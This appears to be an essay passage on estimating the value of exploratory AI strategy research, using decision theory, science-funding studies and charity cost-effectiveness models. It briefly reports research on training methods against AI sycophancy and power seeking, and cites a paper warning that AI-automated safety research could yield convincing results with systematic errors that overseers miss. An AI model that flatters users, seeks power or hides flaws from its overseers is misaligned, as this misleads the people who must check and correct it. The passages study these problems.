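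The agents usually settled on one approach per problem. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So a funder can probably get unusual ideas by asking AI systems for them, but she still has to find out which ones are good.

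People had chosen the ten faults and the tests in advance, so the agents were searching for new methods, not for new problems. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has a benchmark for an unknown fault, so the agents would have nothing to optimise. Much exploratory strategy research also lacks a benchmark to optimise.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a less structured task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents that couldn't see the papers, with one agent for each paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments,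 but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were close to the ones the original authors had started with, but the agents then abandoned promising ideas based on small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both spent less than half of their AI budget. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

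The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Still, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one test with a different model and software. They plan further tests with newer models, and the weaknesses may not last. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Those tests also used tasks with checkable answers.

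### Why judging could become the limit

An agent in Chen and colleagues' experiment learned how well a method worked soon after a half-hour training run. Nobody can find out so quickly how well a proposed treaty on advanced AI would work, because of the slow feedback and rare repetition described earlier.

If AI systems make ideas cheap to generate but not to judge, the cost of searching can fall only as far as the cost of judging. In the earlier Pareto example, a project with a 0.2 chance of a find and a cost of 0.02 was worth running until the best option reached 10. Suppose generating ideas accounts for three quarters of that cost and judging them for the rest. If generating ideas became free, the cost would fall to 0.005 and the stopping point would rise to 40. To raise it further, the funder would need cheaper judging or a better chance of a find. If the AI's ideas were only a quarter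 as likely to be real finds, the stopping point would fall back to 10.

Generating more ideas also produces more mistakes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 strategies, of which 10 are good, and a judge classifies each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. The judge accepts 9 good strategies and 99 bad ones, so only one accepted strategy in 12 is good. Generating 10,000 strategies would leave that proportion unchanged, but improving the judge's accuracy to 99 per cent would raise it to one in two.

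This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of AI safety research are hard to supervise, so AI systems automating it could produce convincing results with serious, systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. At least as much of the work in strategy research is hard to supervise.

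A few tests measure skills that strategy research needs. Redwood Research's LMCA dataset, described by Epoch AI, contains 560 positions in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates the arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and those of experts. This avoids having to decide whether the positions themselves are right. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* gives a similar reason for rating critiques instead of conclusions. One person, Emery Cooper, gave the vast majority of the ratings in that dataset, although others rated some of the critiques as a check.

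A model that does well on such a test could help a funder screen exploratory reports. It might be less reliable for the most valuable findings. If experts would at first dismiss a crucial consideration, a model that closely matched their ratings would rate it low too.

Anthropic uses two tests that don't depend on ratings of arguments. One checks whether a model's answers on conceptual issues are consistent, using 567 human-reviewed constraints. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory in situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with near-copies of itself. Inconsistent answers are good evidence of poor reasoning, but a consistent model can still miss an important option.

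Forecasting is easier to score because the outcomes eventually become known. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports contests in which professional forecasters outscored AI systems in each of four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although chance could explain the gap in one quarter. The professionals still lead individual AI systems on a current leaderboard. Some papers that claim AI matches the best human forecasters test it on questions whose answers are already known, so information about the answers can leak into the test. Even an excellent forecaster could only help compare strategies that somebody had already described.

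*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter business strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If the same happens in AI strategy, estimates of listed options will become easy to produce sooner than reliable judgements of unlisted ones.

### Search now, or wait for better AI researchers?

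Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an example from medicine to explain the case for waiting. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, someone who looks for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. Forethought expects AI systems to improve strategic research too, including research on how to manage the arrival of more advanced AI.

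The earlier formula gives too much credit to a find that AI would soon have made anyway. Suppose AI researchers will certainly make the same find in w years, with the same delay in adopting it. Finding it now then adds only the gain from having it earlier:

value of finding it now = g × the smaller of w and (T − d)

If w is 4, the prospect of AI researchers making the same find halves the value of searching for it now, from 24 to 12 over ten years. Over three years, the value stays at 3 because the AI's version would arrive too late to use. If AI researchers had only an even chance of making the find, its value over ten years would be 18.

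Waiting also affects the quality of the search. Suppose a search today costs 1 and has a 0.2 chance of making a find that nobody would otherwise make. If the find is worth 24 over ten years, the search is worth 0.2 × 24 − 1 = 3.8. If AI could do the search in two years for 0.1, with the same chance of success, the find would be worth 18 and the search would be worth 0.2 × 18 − 0.1 = 3.5, slightly less than searching today. If AI also doubled the chance of success, the search would be worth 0.4 × 18 − 0.1 = 7.1. A funder therefore has good reason to wait for AI that is better at finding and judging strategies, but a lower price alone may not be reason enough.

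Forethought lists several cases where waiting is a mistake. Some problems will arise before AI can help with them, such as people trying to seize power with only moderately advanced AI. Some opportunities also close early. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever leads in advanced AI will share the benefits, since each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the gains to a one-in-five chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to agree, so an AI that came up with the treaty then would be too late.

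Institutions and treaties also take years to set up, and better AI researchers might not shorten that much. Forethought worries that AI will discover important new considerations and that people will ignore them because of institutional inertia, vested interests or distrust of AI advice. In the formula, AI could greatly reduce the time needed to find something but hardly change d. Forethought sees limited value in preparing now for problems that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology, though it would still like a few people to develop expertise in them.

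A funder can also pay to make AI help arrive sooner. Forethought suggests collecting specialised data and preparing well-defined questions for AI systems to work on. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes designs for tools that would give people a more accurate view of their situation. When the funder records and compares what different search methods find, she could include these tools.

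Exploratory work that she can't finish in time may still be useful to later AI researchers. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can hand them even a very incomplete research agenda, and that without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that this guidance helps. Their agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But those agents could use benchmarks to see when an idea was failing. An AI working on strategy would have no such score, so a written record of the considerations people had found and the objections they couldn't answer could make more difference there.

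## Is the value of exploratory research systematically underestimated?

The claim that people undervalue exploratory research may mean that the fixed-menu formula gives too low a figure, that funders' overall judgements are too low, or that the field spends too little. Each of these can be true while the others are false. Even if the formula's figure is too low, a funder who never uses it may be far too optimistic about exploratory projects. And if only a handful of people can do such work well, the field may spend enough on it even though every funder underrates it.

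### The formula's figure

The case against the formula doesn't depend on how good the missing options are. If M is the funder's menu and C is an option she hasn't listed, then:

max over M and C together of E(u(a)) ≥ max over M alone of E(u(a))

Adding C can't lower the best value she can achieve, because she can still choose everything she could choose before, and it raises that value whenever C is better than what she has. The formula counts the addition as zero, so any error in its figure for the benefit of a search must be an underestimate.

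This assumes she judges the new option correctly. Suppose her best existing option yields 10, and one find in five is worth 40 while the rest are worth nothing. If she can tell good finds from bad ones, she gains an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 per find. If she mistakenly adopts half of the bad ones, she loses 10 each time and the average gain drops to 2. The search leaves her worse off if she adopts more than 75 per cent of the bad finds. If only one find in twenty is good, that threshold falls to about 16 per cent, so her judgement matters more when good options are rare.

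She also has to count the cost of searching. If a search costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of a find worth 6 to her on average, its expected benefit is 0.6. The formula's figure of 0 is too low, but she should still turn the search down because the cost exceeds the benefit.

The final condition is that nobody else reacts to her having the option. If a government discovers how to break a treaty without being detected, other countries may refuse to sign it. The government would then have been better off without the discovery, even if it never meant to cheat.

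Leaving out options also distorts the estimated value of studying the listed ones, making it too high or too low. In the original example, learning whether B works was worth 6, but it would be worth nothing to a funder who already had the option that yields 40. Suppose instead that the extra option yielded 25 when B fails and nothing when B works. The funder would expect 17.5 without the study and 26.5 with it, so the study would be worth 9 rather than 6.

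The formula therefore underestimates the benefit of discovery if these conditions hold. This is the safest of the claims because it follows from the definition of a maximum, but it is also the least useful to a funder, since a benefit above zero may still be tiny.

### When the first bit of research is worth nothing

A second result in decision theory might seem to count against small exploratory projects in particular. In 1984 Radner and Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain the conditions. As the decision-maker gets more information, starting from none, the probability of each possible finding must change smoothly, and so must her best action. With very little information, she then does almost the same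 thing whatever the finding, so it hardly matters which one she gets.

Free information never has negative value to a decision-maker, so information that is worthless at first but useful in large amounts must bring increasing returns somewhere in between. According to Chade and Schlee, this means that people won't buy small quantities of information and will tend to specialise in producing it.

When a policy can be adjusted continuously, the value of research can rise slowly at first as its accuracy improves. Suppose a funder can set a policy anywhere on a scale from −1 to 1. The right setting is equally likely to be either end, and her loss is the square of her distance from it. A study that is right 55 per cent of the time leads her to move the policy from 0 to either 0.1 or −0.1, which reduces her expected loss by only 1 per cent. A study that is right 80 per cent of the time reduces it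 by 36 per cent.

The effect can be sharper when there are only a few separate actions to choose from. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, notes that each action is then best over a whole region of beliefs. Information that leaves the decision-maker in the same region is worth nothing. This applies to the trial of intervention B, which yields 30 with probability 0.3. The table shows the trial's value when the safe option A yields 10, as before, and when A yields 9, which makes A and B equally good initially.

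| How often the trial is right | Value if A yields 10 | Value if A yields 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0 |
| 53% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 3.40 | 3.78 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 6.30 |

When A yields 10, the trial is worthless unless it is right more than about 54 per cent of the time. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy above 50 costs 0.1. A trial that is right 60 per cent of the time costs 1 and is worth 0.8, so the funder should refuse it. One that is right 80 per cent of the time costs 3 and is worth 3.4, so she should buy it. When A yields 9, even the first percentage point above 50 is worth something, because she has no initial preference that the evidence must overturn.

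A small exploratory project usually has a small chance of finding something that changes the decision completely, and otherwise finds nothing, rather than shifting every belief slightly. Chade and Schlee give a similar example, in which one result is very unlikely but proves which state is true. In such cases, a small amount of information can change beliefs a lot, so the conditions for the Radner and Stiglitz result don't hold.

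In the funder's problem, a 0.01 chance of learning for certain whether B works is worth 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Doubling the chance doubles the value, so even a very small chance has some value. The search for intervention C works the same way, because its value is the probability of discovery multiplied by the gain from a find.

The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information, as Radner and Stiglitz themselves noted. Whitmeyer measures it by how far the research is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs. If the decision-maker has a real choice to make and can pick the most useful research for each amount of information, the first small amount always has positive marginal value. If someone picks the least useful research for each amount instead, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

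One common measure of this kind is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. By that measure, a trial of B that is right 53 per cent of the time gives as much information as a one-in-400 chance of learning the truth. But with A at 10, the trial is worth nothing and the one-in-400 chance is worth 0.015. A funder with little money should therefore prefer a small chance of a decisive answer to a guaranteed vague one, at least when the vague one couldn't change her mind.

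So the theorem doesn't explain why small exploratory projects look worthless. Some may be worthless because the work has a minimum size. If a researcher needs three months to learn a subject before she can notice what others have missed, a two-week project has almost no chance of finding anything they missed. A funder who gave up after a few two-week projects would then be wrong about projects of three months or more.

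### Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

The evidence on whether funders' own judgements are too low comes from science funding. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the most careful test. The researchers worked with an American medical school that had invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. Each of 142 leading researchers at the school scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

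A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard medical list. Boudreau and colleagues then measured its novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of published research. They estimate that moving from the least novel proposal to the most novel lowered the score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), about one standard deviation of the scores. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of the proposals.

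The experiment assigned reviewers at random but could not randomize how novel the proposals were. The estimate comes from 689 evaluations of proposals from inside the university, where Boudreau and colleagues could adjust for the topic, the format and the applicant's publication record. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may actually have worse prospects on average.

Even then, the low scores could mislead a funder looking for new options. Only options better than her current best are worth anything to her, so a reviewer can correctly estimate a novel proposal's average impact and still give a low score to the proposal that would help her most.

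Other evidence on grants is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites studies that found a penalty for high-risk proposals at the European Research Council and lower ratings for novel scientists in a Swiss programme. But *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found no statistically significant association between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The paper takes this as support for the view that grants favour conventional ideas. That seems too strong, since we would also expect to find no association if reviewers ignored novelty.

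Journals seem to favour novel research. The University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) describes a study by Teplitskiy and others of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. An earlier version of the study, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, reports that at a leading life sciences journal the acceptance rate was 18.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. A middle-ranking journal showed no clear preference.

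These findings are compatible with a penalty for novel proposals. Journal editors can see how the research turned out, but grant reviewers have to predict it. Novel projects that failed before anyone wrote a paper also never reached the journals.

### How novel papers fare later

If reviewers were right to mark novel work down, we might expect it to have less influence later. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Only 11 per cent of the papers were novel. Papers counted as highly novel if their novelty score was in the top 1 per cent of their field.

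Over 14 years, a highly novel paper had 40 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent in its field than a comparable paper with no new combinations. If the ordinary paper's chance was 1 per cent, the novel paper's was about 1.4 per cent. Its citations were also less predictable, with 15 per cent higher dispersion. Among papers with equally many citations, highly novel ones had 26 per cent higher odds of being cited by another highly cited paper.

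In their first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They became more likely to be from the fourth year onwards, while moderately novel papers took at least nine years. The highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, was 18 per cent lower. Judging them by their journal or early citations would therefore have underrated them.

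This sample also leaves out failures, because a novel project that produced no paper isn't among the million papers. If novel projects fail more often, the average novel project does worse than the average novel paper. Citations also measure influence on other researchers rather than better decisions.

These studies apply only partly to AI strategy. A funder of AI strategy research is more like the medical reviewers than the journal editors, because she usually sees a short proposal and must imagine the results. If she chooses by a panel's average scores, she may well reject the most unusual proposals. But all these studies measure novelty by unusual combinations of keywords or journals, and a paper can combine distant fields without giving anyone a new option. Also, an idea that takes four years to be recognized may be very valuable in medicine but come too late for a decision about advanced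 AI.

### Reasons to expect overestimation

Some errors in a funder's judgement should make exploratory research look better than it is. One arises when she chooses the option with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this option will on average be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates were unbiased before she chose, because she is more likely to choose an option when its estimate happens to be too high.

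Suppose two projects are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 6 or 14. The estimates are right on average. But if a funder picks the project with the higher estimate, that estimate will be 14 three times out of four, so it averages 12. With five such projects it averages 13.75, even though each is still worth 10, because there are more chances for at least one estimate to be too high.

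When funders pick the projects with the highest estimates, the exploratory projects they pick tend to be more overestimated than the others, because estimates of exploratory projects are less precise. Suppose a well-understood project is worth 10 and its estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. An exploratory project is worth 7, and its estimate is equally likely to be −1 or 15. A funder who picks the higher estimate chooses the exploratory project half the time and gets 8.5 on average. She would get 10 if she always chose the well-understood project.

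The remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, with larger adjustments for less precise estimates. Suppose projects are worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors in the exploratory project's estimate have a standard deviation of 8, an estimate of 15 should become about 8.4. If the errors in the well-understood project's estimate have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 11 should become 10.4. (These figures assume normally distributed true values and errors.) The well-understood project now has the higher estimate. Askell's argument for preferring the less-tested option applies only after this correction.

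The curse also affects the funder's current best option. If she thinks it is worth 10 but it is really worth 8, a new option only has to beat 8. With the Pareto distribution used earlier, the expected gain from a find is then 0.125 rather than 0.1. So the same error can make her overvalue both a particular exploratory proposal and what she already does.

Reviewers may also overrate ideas that nobody has tried. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 natural language processing researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or an AI system. Other experts then reviewed the resulting short papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. In an earlier study, reviewers had judged the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones. Once researchers had carried out the ideas, the AI ideas' scores for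 novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, and the human ideas scored higher on many of these measures.

The study compared AI ideas with human ideas, not exploratory research with other research, and AI systems have improved since. It is still relevant to exploratory strategy work because it shows that experts can be impressed by an idea's novelty and then think less of the idea after seeing it tried. In AI strategy, an idea may never be tried. For example, a proposal for an international agency can keep its high initial score for years because the agency can't be set up and tested in 100 hours.

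Most of the people who say that exploratory AI strategy research deserves more money also have a stake in the answer, because they do that research or work with people who do. Suppose such a researcher would say so 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 85 per cent if it were false. A funder who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should raise that to only about 53 per cent after hearing her say it. Ten colleagues who agree with her don't provide ten times as much evidence if they have all read the same essays and need the same grants.

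This bias may be more complicated than a preference for one's own field. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest proposals scored about one point out of ten lower than the most distant. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this difference can be read as an effect of distance. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that experts notice more flaws, and that the pattern didn't fit reviewers serving their private interests. But a scientist can be hard on a rival's proposal and still believe that her field needs more money.

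The evidence suggests that review panels mark down the most unusual proposals, perhaps by more than they should, but it doesn't show that funders systematically undervalue exploratory research overall. The optimizer's curse and the appeal of untested ideas push valuations up, especially when one enthusiastic person makes the decision. On balance, funders could be overvaluing or undervaluing exploratory AI strategy research, and the error probably differs from one funder to another.

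A funder could test her own judgement by funding a random sample of the exploratory proposals just below her cut-off, then asking people who don't know the original scores to compare the results with those of proposals just above it. If the two groups did equally well, her scores wouldn't be much use for predicting results near the cut-off. With a discovery probability of 0.05, she would need many projects to learn anything from the discoveries alone, so she would have to rely partly on judgements of the quality of the work.

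### Does the field spend too little?

A field can spend too little on exploratory research even if every funder estimates its value perfectly, because the benefits of a discovery don't all go to whoever paid for it. Suppose five organisations would each gain 30 from a discovery, and a search has a 0.1 chance of producing one. The search is worth 3 to each organisation and 15 to all five. If it costs 6, none of them will fund it alone, even though they should fund it together.

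The search may go unfunded even when it is cheap enough for one organisation to pay for alone. Suppose it costs 2. Each organisation would buy it if it were the only one, but would rather let another pay. If they decide separately and simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with a probability of just under 0.1, leaving about a 60 per cent chance that nobody pays.

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies a version of this problem that unfolds over time. Several players repeatedly divide their effort between a safe option and a risky one whose average payoff nobody knows, and everyone sees everyone else's results. Each player is tempted to let the others experiment. But each also has a reason to experiment now, because her results may encourage others to experiment later, and she will learn from their results too. This encouragement raises the amount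 of experimenting, but not to the level that would be best for the group.

How well this model describes AI strategy depends on what the funders want. It fits AI companies and governments fairly well. For example, a company that paid for research into how developers could verify one another's promises would share the benefits with its competitors. The model fits altruistic funders badly, because a funder who cares about the outcome for everyone values the benefits of a finding no matter who uses it. Five funders with exactly the same aims and beliefs would have no reason to leave the costs to others, though they might still fail to coordinate. In practice, altruistic funders disagree about what matters and want their own organisations to do well, so some of the problem probably remains.

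The argument also applies to other research, since anybody can use a published measurement for free. Exploratory findings may be harder to keep private, because a new option often fits in a sentence, but that would make the problem only somewhat worse for exploratory research.

A different argument concerns which questions researchers choose. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) models questions as points on a line, where questions close together tend to have similar answers, so knowing one answer helps people guess the answers to nearby questions. A decision-maker acts on a guess only if it is precise enough. A discovery too close to existing knowledge teaches her little that she couldn't have guessed, while one too far away leaves her guesses about the questions in between too vague to use.

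With distance measured in suitable units, a single discovery at distance d beyond the edge of existing knowledge is worth d − d²/6, for any distance up to 4. The value is 0.83 at distance 1, reaches its maximum of 1.5 at distance 3, and falls to 1.33 at distance 4, so more novelty isn't always better.

Researchers in the model bear the cost of searching, and harder questions cost more. They therefore choose distances between 2 and 3 when they push beyond existing knowledge, and put in too little effort, so they fail more often than society would like. Carnehl and Schneider also find that a patient funder may want a "moonshot", meaning a discovery further away than 3. It does less good at first, but it gives the next researcher a fixed point to work towards. In one of their examples, the next researcher takes a step of 2.1 after an ordinary first discovery, and fills in the midpoint after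 a moonshot at distance 6. Their formulas give these totals if both researchers succeed:

| First discovery | Value after the first discovery | Value after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at distance 3 | 1.50 | 2.87 |
| Moonshot, at distance 6 | 1.15 | 3.00 |

The moonshot loses about 0.35 in the first period and gains about 0.13 in every later one. On these figures alone, it is worthwhile only for a funder who values each period at more than about 72 per cent of the one before. The full model also allows for failure, and the second researcher is less likely to fail after the moonshot than after the ordinary discovery.

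Carnehl and Schneider prove that moonshots are worth funding only when research is moderately expensive and the funder is patient enough. If research is free, researchers already choose the best distance from existing knowledge. If it is very expensive, the next researcher will probably fail and the moonshot will lead nowhere. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) also emphasizes the role of cost. In a two-period version where research is free, an ideal planner never overshoots the best distance in order to fill the gap later. Moonshots are therefore useful for correcting a distortion in researchers' choices, and the case for funding them weakens as that distortion shrinks.

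The model supports moonshots in AI strategy less than it first appears to, because a short horizon has the same effect as impatience. If each period takes two years and there is a 30 per cent chance that the important decisions will be over by the end of it, the funder should value the next period at no more than 70 per cent of this one, which is just below the threshold in the example. Researchers in the model are also too cautious because research is expensive, and cheap AI labour would reduce that expense, although judging the answers might remain expensive.

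The model also leaves out unawareness, because everyone in it can see every question on the line and lacks only the answers. It can explain why researchers avoid distant questions they have thought of, but not how much anyone should pay to find questions nobody has asked. It also doesn't show that total spending is too low. Its researchers choose questions too close to existing knowledge and put too little effort into them, but a funder might correct the choice of questions without a bigger budget by rewarding people for opening up subjects that others then develop.

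To show that the field as a whole spends too little, someone would have to estimate what the next dollar would achieve, which may be much less than the average dollar achieves. Suppose a field has ten people who are good at this work, and each costs 1 a year and has a 0.1 chance a year of a find worth 30. Their expected return is three times what they cost. If the next ten people cost the same but have only a 0.02 chance, their expected return is 0.6 times what they cost, and the field should stop at ten even if the average return is high.

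We can't infer from past discoveries how likely the average project is to find something, let alone the next one. The claim that the field spends too little is therefore unproven. It is most plausible for companies and governments, which have clear reasons to leave the searching to others. For philanthropic funders, the theory gives only weak support for the claim, which a shortage of good researchers could easily outweigh.

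## How can a funder estimate the value of an exploratory project?

A funder considering one proposal needs to know whether that project is worth its price, not whether the whole field spends too little. People in effective altruism have been quantifying the value of exploration since at least 2012. Most of their models concern global health, where it is easier to measure how much money a finding redirects and how much good it does.

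### Models built for charity

Giving What We Can's *Estimating the Effectiveness of DCP2* (2012) estimates the value of further work by the Disease Control Priorities project, the source of the health data that Ord analysed. It models the project as drawing interventions at random from a large pool and paying about $100,000 to assess each one. Donors who follow the project move $530 million to an intervention only if it beats the project's current best recommendation. The modellers fitted a lognormal distribution to the interventions already assessed, simulated many draws and averaged the improvements.

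They estimated that a dollar spent on assessment saves 89 years of healthy life, compared with 0.33 for a dollar spent on the best treatment the project had found. The gap looks absurdly large mainly because the estimate assumes that each study redirects spending worth 5,300 times its own cost. The average study improves the recommendation by only about 0.017 years per dollar, or 5 per cent. If a study could redirect only $2 million, it would do no more good than spending the same money on the treatment as the study cost.

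This model allows for finding options that donors had not listed, because the bag holds interventions that nobody has assessed. But it assumes that every draw produces something and that new draws come from the same distribution as the old ones. Giving What We Can points out that the project may have looked at the most promising interventions first. In a second post, Giving What We Can allowed for errors in the assessments, which lowered the estimated value of the research but left it much higher than that of the best treatment.

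A funder can also estimate the value of creating an option. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *What is the expected value of creating a GiveWell top charity?* (2016), a team that had just founded a charity estimated the value of its own work. GiveWell had given the team a 15 per cent chance of joining its list of top charities, which the team expected to share $80 million a year. The team split this into a 5 per cent chance of attracting a third of that money and a 10 per cent chance of attracting a twentieth, for an expected total of about $1.7 million a year. After adding other factors, it concluded that its members were each doing as much good as someone donating $400,000 a year. Crediting only the senior staff raised the figure about tenfold, to $4.1 million each.

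The $1.7 million counts money that the new charity would receive, much of which would otherwise have gone to other top charities. The team thought its charity would be about as cost-effective as those, so moving the money would do little good unless the others could not use more funding. Charity Entrepreneurship acknowledges that the estimate doesn't account for double counting. A funder of AI strategy research would make the same mistake if she valued a new idea by how many people adopted it, without asking what they would have done otherwise.

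Dalton modelled research into vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases. Like exploratory AI strategy research, this work can add new options. He found it plausibly four times as cost-effective as the charities Giving What We Can recommended, but warned against taking the figure at face value.

*How Important is Exploration and Prioritization?* (2025), a report written in 2022, covers altruistic projects in general. It distinguishes exploration, which means looking for new projects, from prioritization, which means comparing known ones. Its main claim about exploration is that people should spend more than half their effort on it. Its author gave this claim a 45 per cent chance of being true, and only a 20 per cent chance of being true for roughly the reasons in the report's model.

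A simpler calculation than the report's shows how much this claim depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose a community spends a share s of its effort searching and the rest on the best project it finds. If project values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the typical value of the best of n finds grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The community's output is then proportional to s^(1/α) × (1 − s), which is highest when s = 1/(1 + α). The best share is a third with the exponent of 2 used earlier, and 43 per cent with the 1.31 measured for Bing's experiments. It exceeds a half only if the exponent is below 1, in which case the average project has infinite value unless something caps it.

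If 16 equally promising projects have unrelated values, the model puts one seventeenth of the effort into direct work and the rest into evaluating which project to prioritize. If the values are strongly correlated, direct work might get a quarter. Both results assume that evaluation reveals the best project, which the author calls quite unrealistic. The report also ignores harm and the possibility of thinner tails, and its author no longer endorses all of it.

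A funder who only wants to know which listed option to study next can use a simpler score, μ² + σ², where μ is her estimate of the good an option does per dollar and σ is the standard deviation of the change a study could make to that estimate. If she gives each option an amount proportional to μ, the total good it does is proportional to μ². The expected total after a study is proportional to μ² + σ², so the study adds σ². An option with a μ of 6 and a σ of 9 scores 117, while one with a μ of 10 and a σ of 2 scores 104, so the first has priority even though its current estimate is lower.

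The rule expresses Askell's preference for less-tested options as a formula. Like her argument, it can't be used to rank an option nobody has thought of. It also fails when estimates can fall below zero, because an option estimated at −10 gets the same credit as one estimated at 10, even though the funder would give nothing to the option at −10.

### What GiveWell calculates

GiveWell has gone furthest in using such estimates to make real decisions. GiveWell (2026) reports that in 2025 it made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, to improve its later funding decisions. That was about a tenth of its grantmaking.

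Brown gives a worked example in *How does research affect philanthropy?*. A study costs $2 million and has a 30 per cent chance of convincing GiveWell to fund a programme. If it does, $10 million a year will go to that programme for ten years and do 11 times as much good as cash transfers to poor households, instead of 10 times. Before discounting, the study's expected benefit is 0.3 × $100 million × (11 − 10), or $30 million in cash transfers, which is 15 times its cost. Discounting the later years reduces this to 12 times.

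The study is only slightly better than funding programmes directly, because the alternative use of the money is worth 10 times cash. It would lose that advantage if the chance of a positive result fell from 30 per cent to about 25. If the programme turned out to be worth 12 times cash instead of 11, the study would be worth twice as much. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes the framework as one input in deciding whether to fund new research.

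Some of these studies proved valuable. A $4 million trial of New Incentives, which gives small payments to Nigerian families who have their children vaccinated, led to more than $100 million in later grants. A trial of No Lean Season, to which GiveWell contributed $250,000, found much smaller effects than earlier trials had, so GiveWell avoided directing about $5 million a year to the programme. Both programmes were already known funding options when the trials began.

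GiveWell's closest estimate of the value of a search is for its grant to an incubator at the charity Evidence Action. GiveWell (2018) gave about $5 million to test ideas that had research behind them but no organisation to carry them out. It already knew of about 15 such ideas, so most were known but not yet available to fund. It thought the grant was about nine times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It also accepted that the grant would probably have failed if the incubator produced only charities as good as the existing ones while those still needed money, a condition the 2016 model did not include.

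When GiveWell renewed the grant for $14 million, it published more of its guesses in *Evidence Action Accelerator* (2022). It expected the incubator to find programmes that could use $40 million a year at 8 times the value of cash, compared with 6 times elsewhere, and assumed it would fund them for ten years. It also guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that the programmes would have grown without the incubator. Before discounting, these figures imply a benefit worth $400 million in cash (0.5 × $40 million × 10 × 2), or about 29 times the value of cash for each dollar of the grant. If the new programmes were worth 7 times cash instead of 8, the benefit would halve.

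GiveWell has sometimes paid for a search without knowing what it would find. It asked GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households, to propose changes that might make GiveDirectly's programme more effective. One GiveWell programme director had expected health-related ideas, such as payments to pregnant women. The ideas GiveWell chose to test included giving grants to local businesses and building footbridges so people could reach markets. GiveWell's chief executive said on a podcast in March 2026 that GiveWell would "sort of get the wrong answer" on its own.

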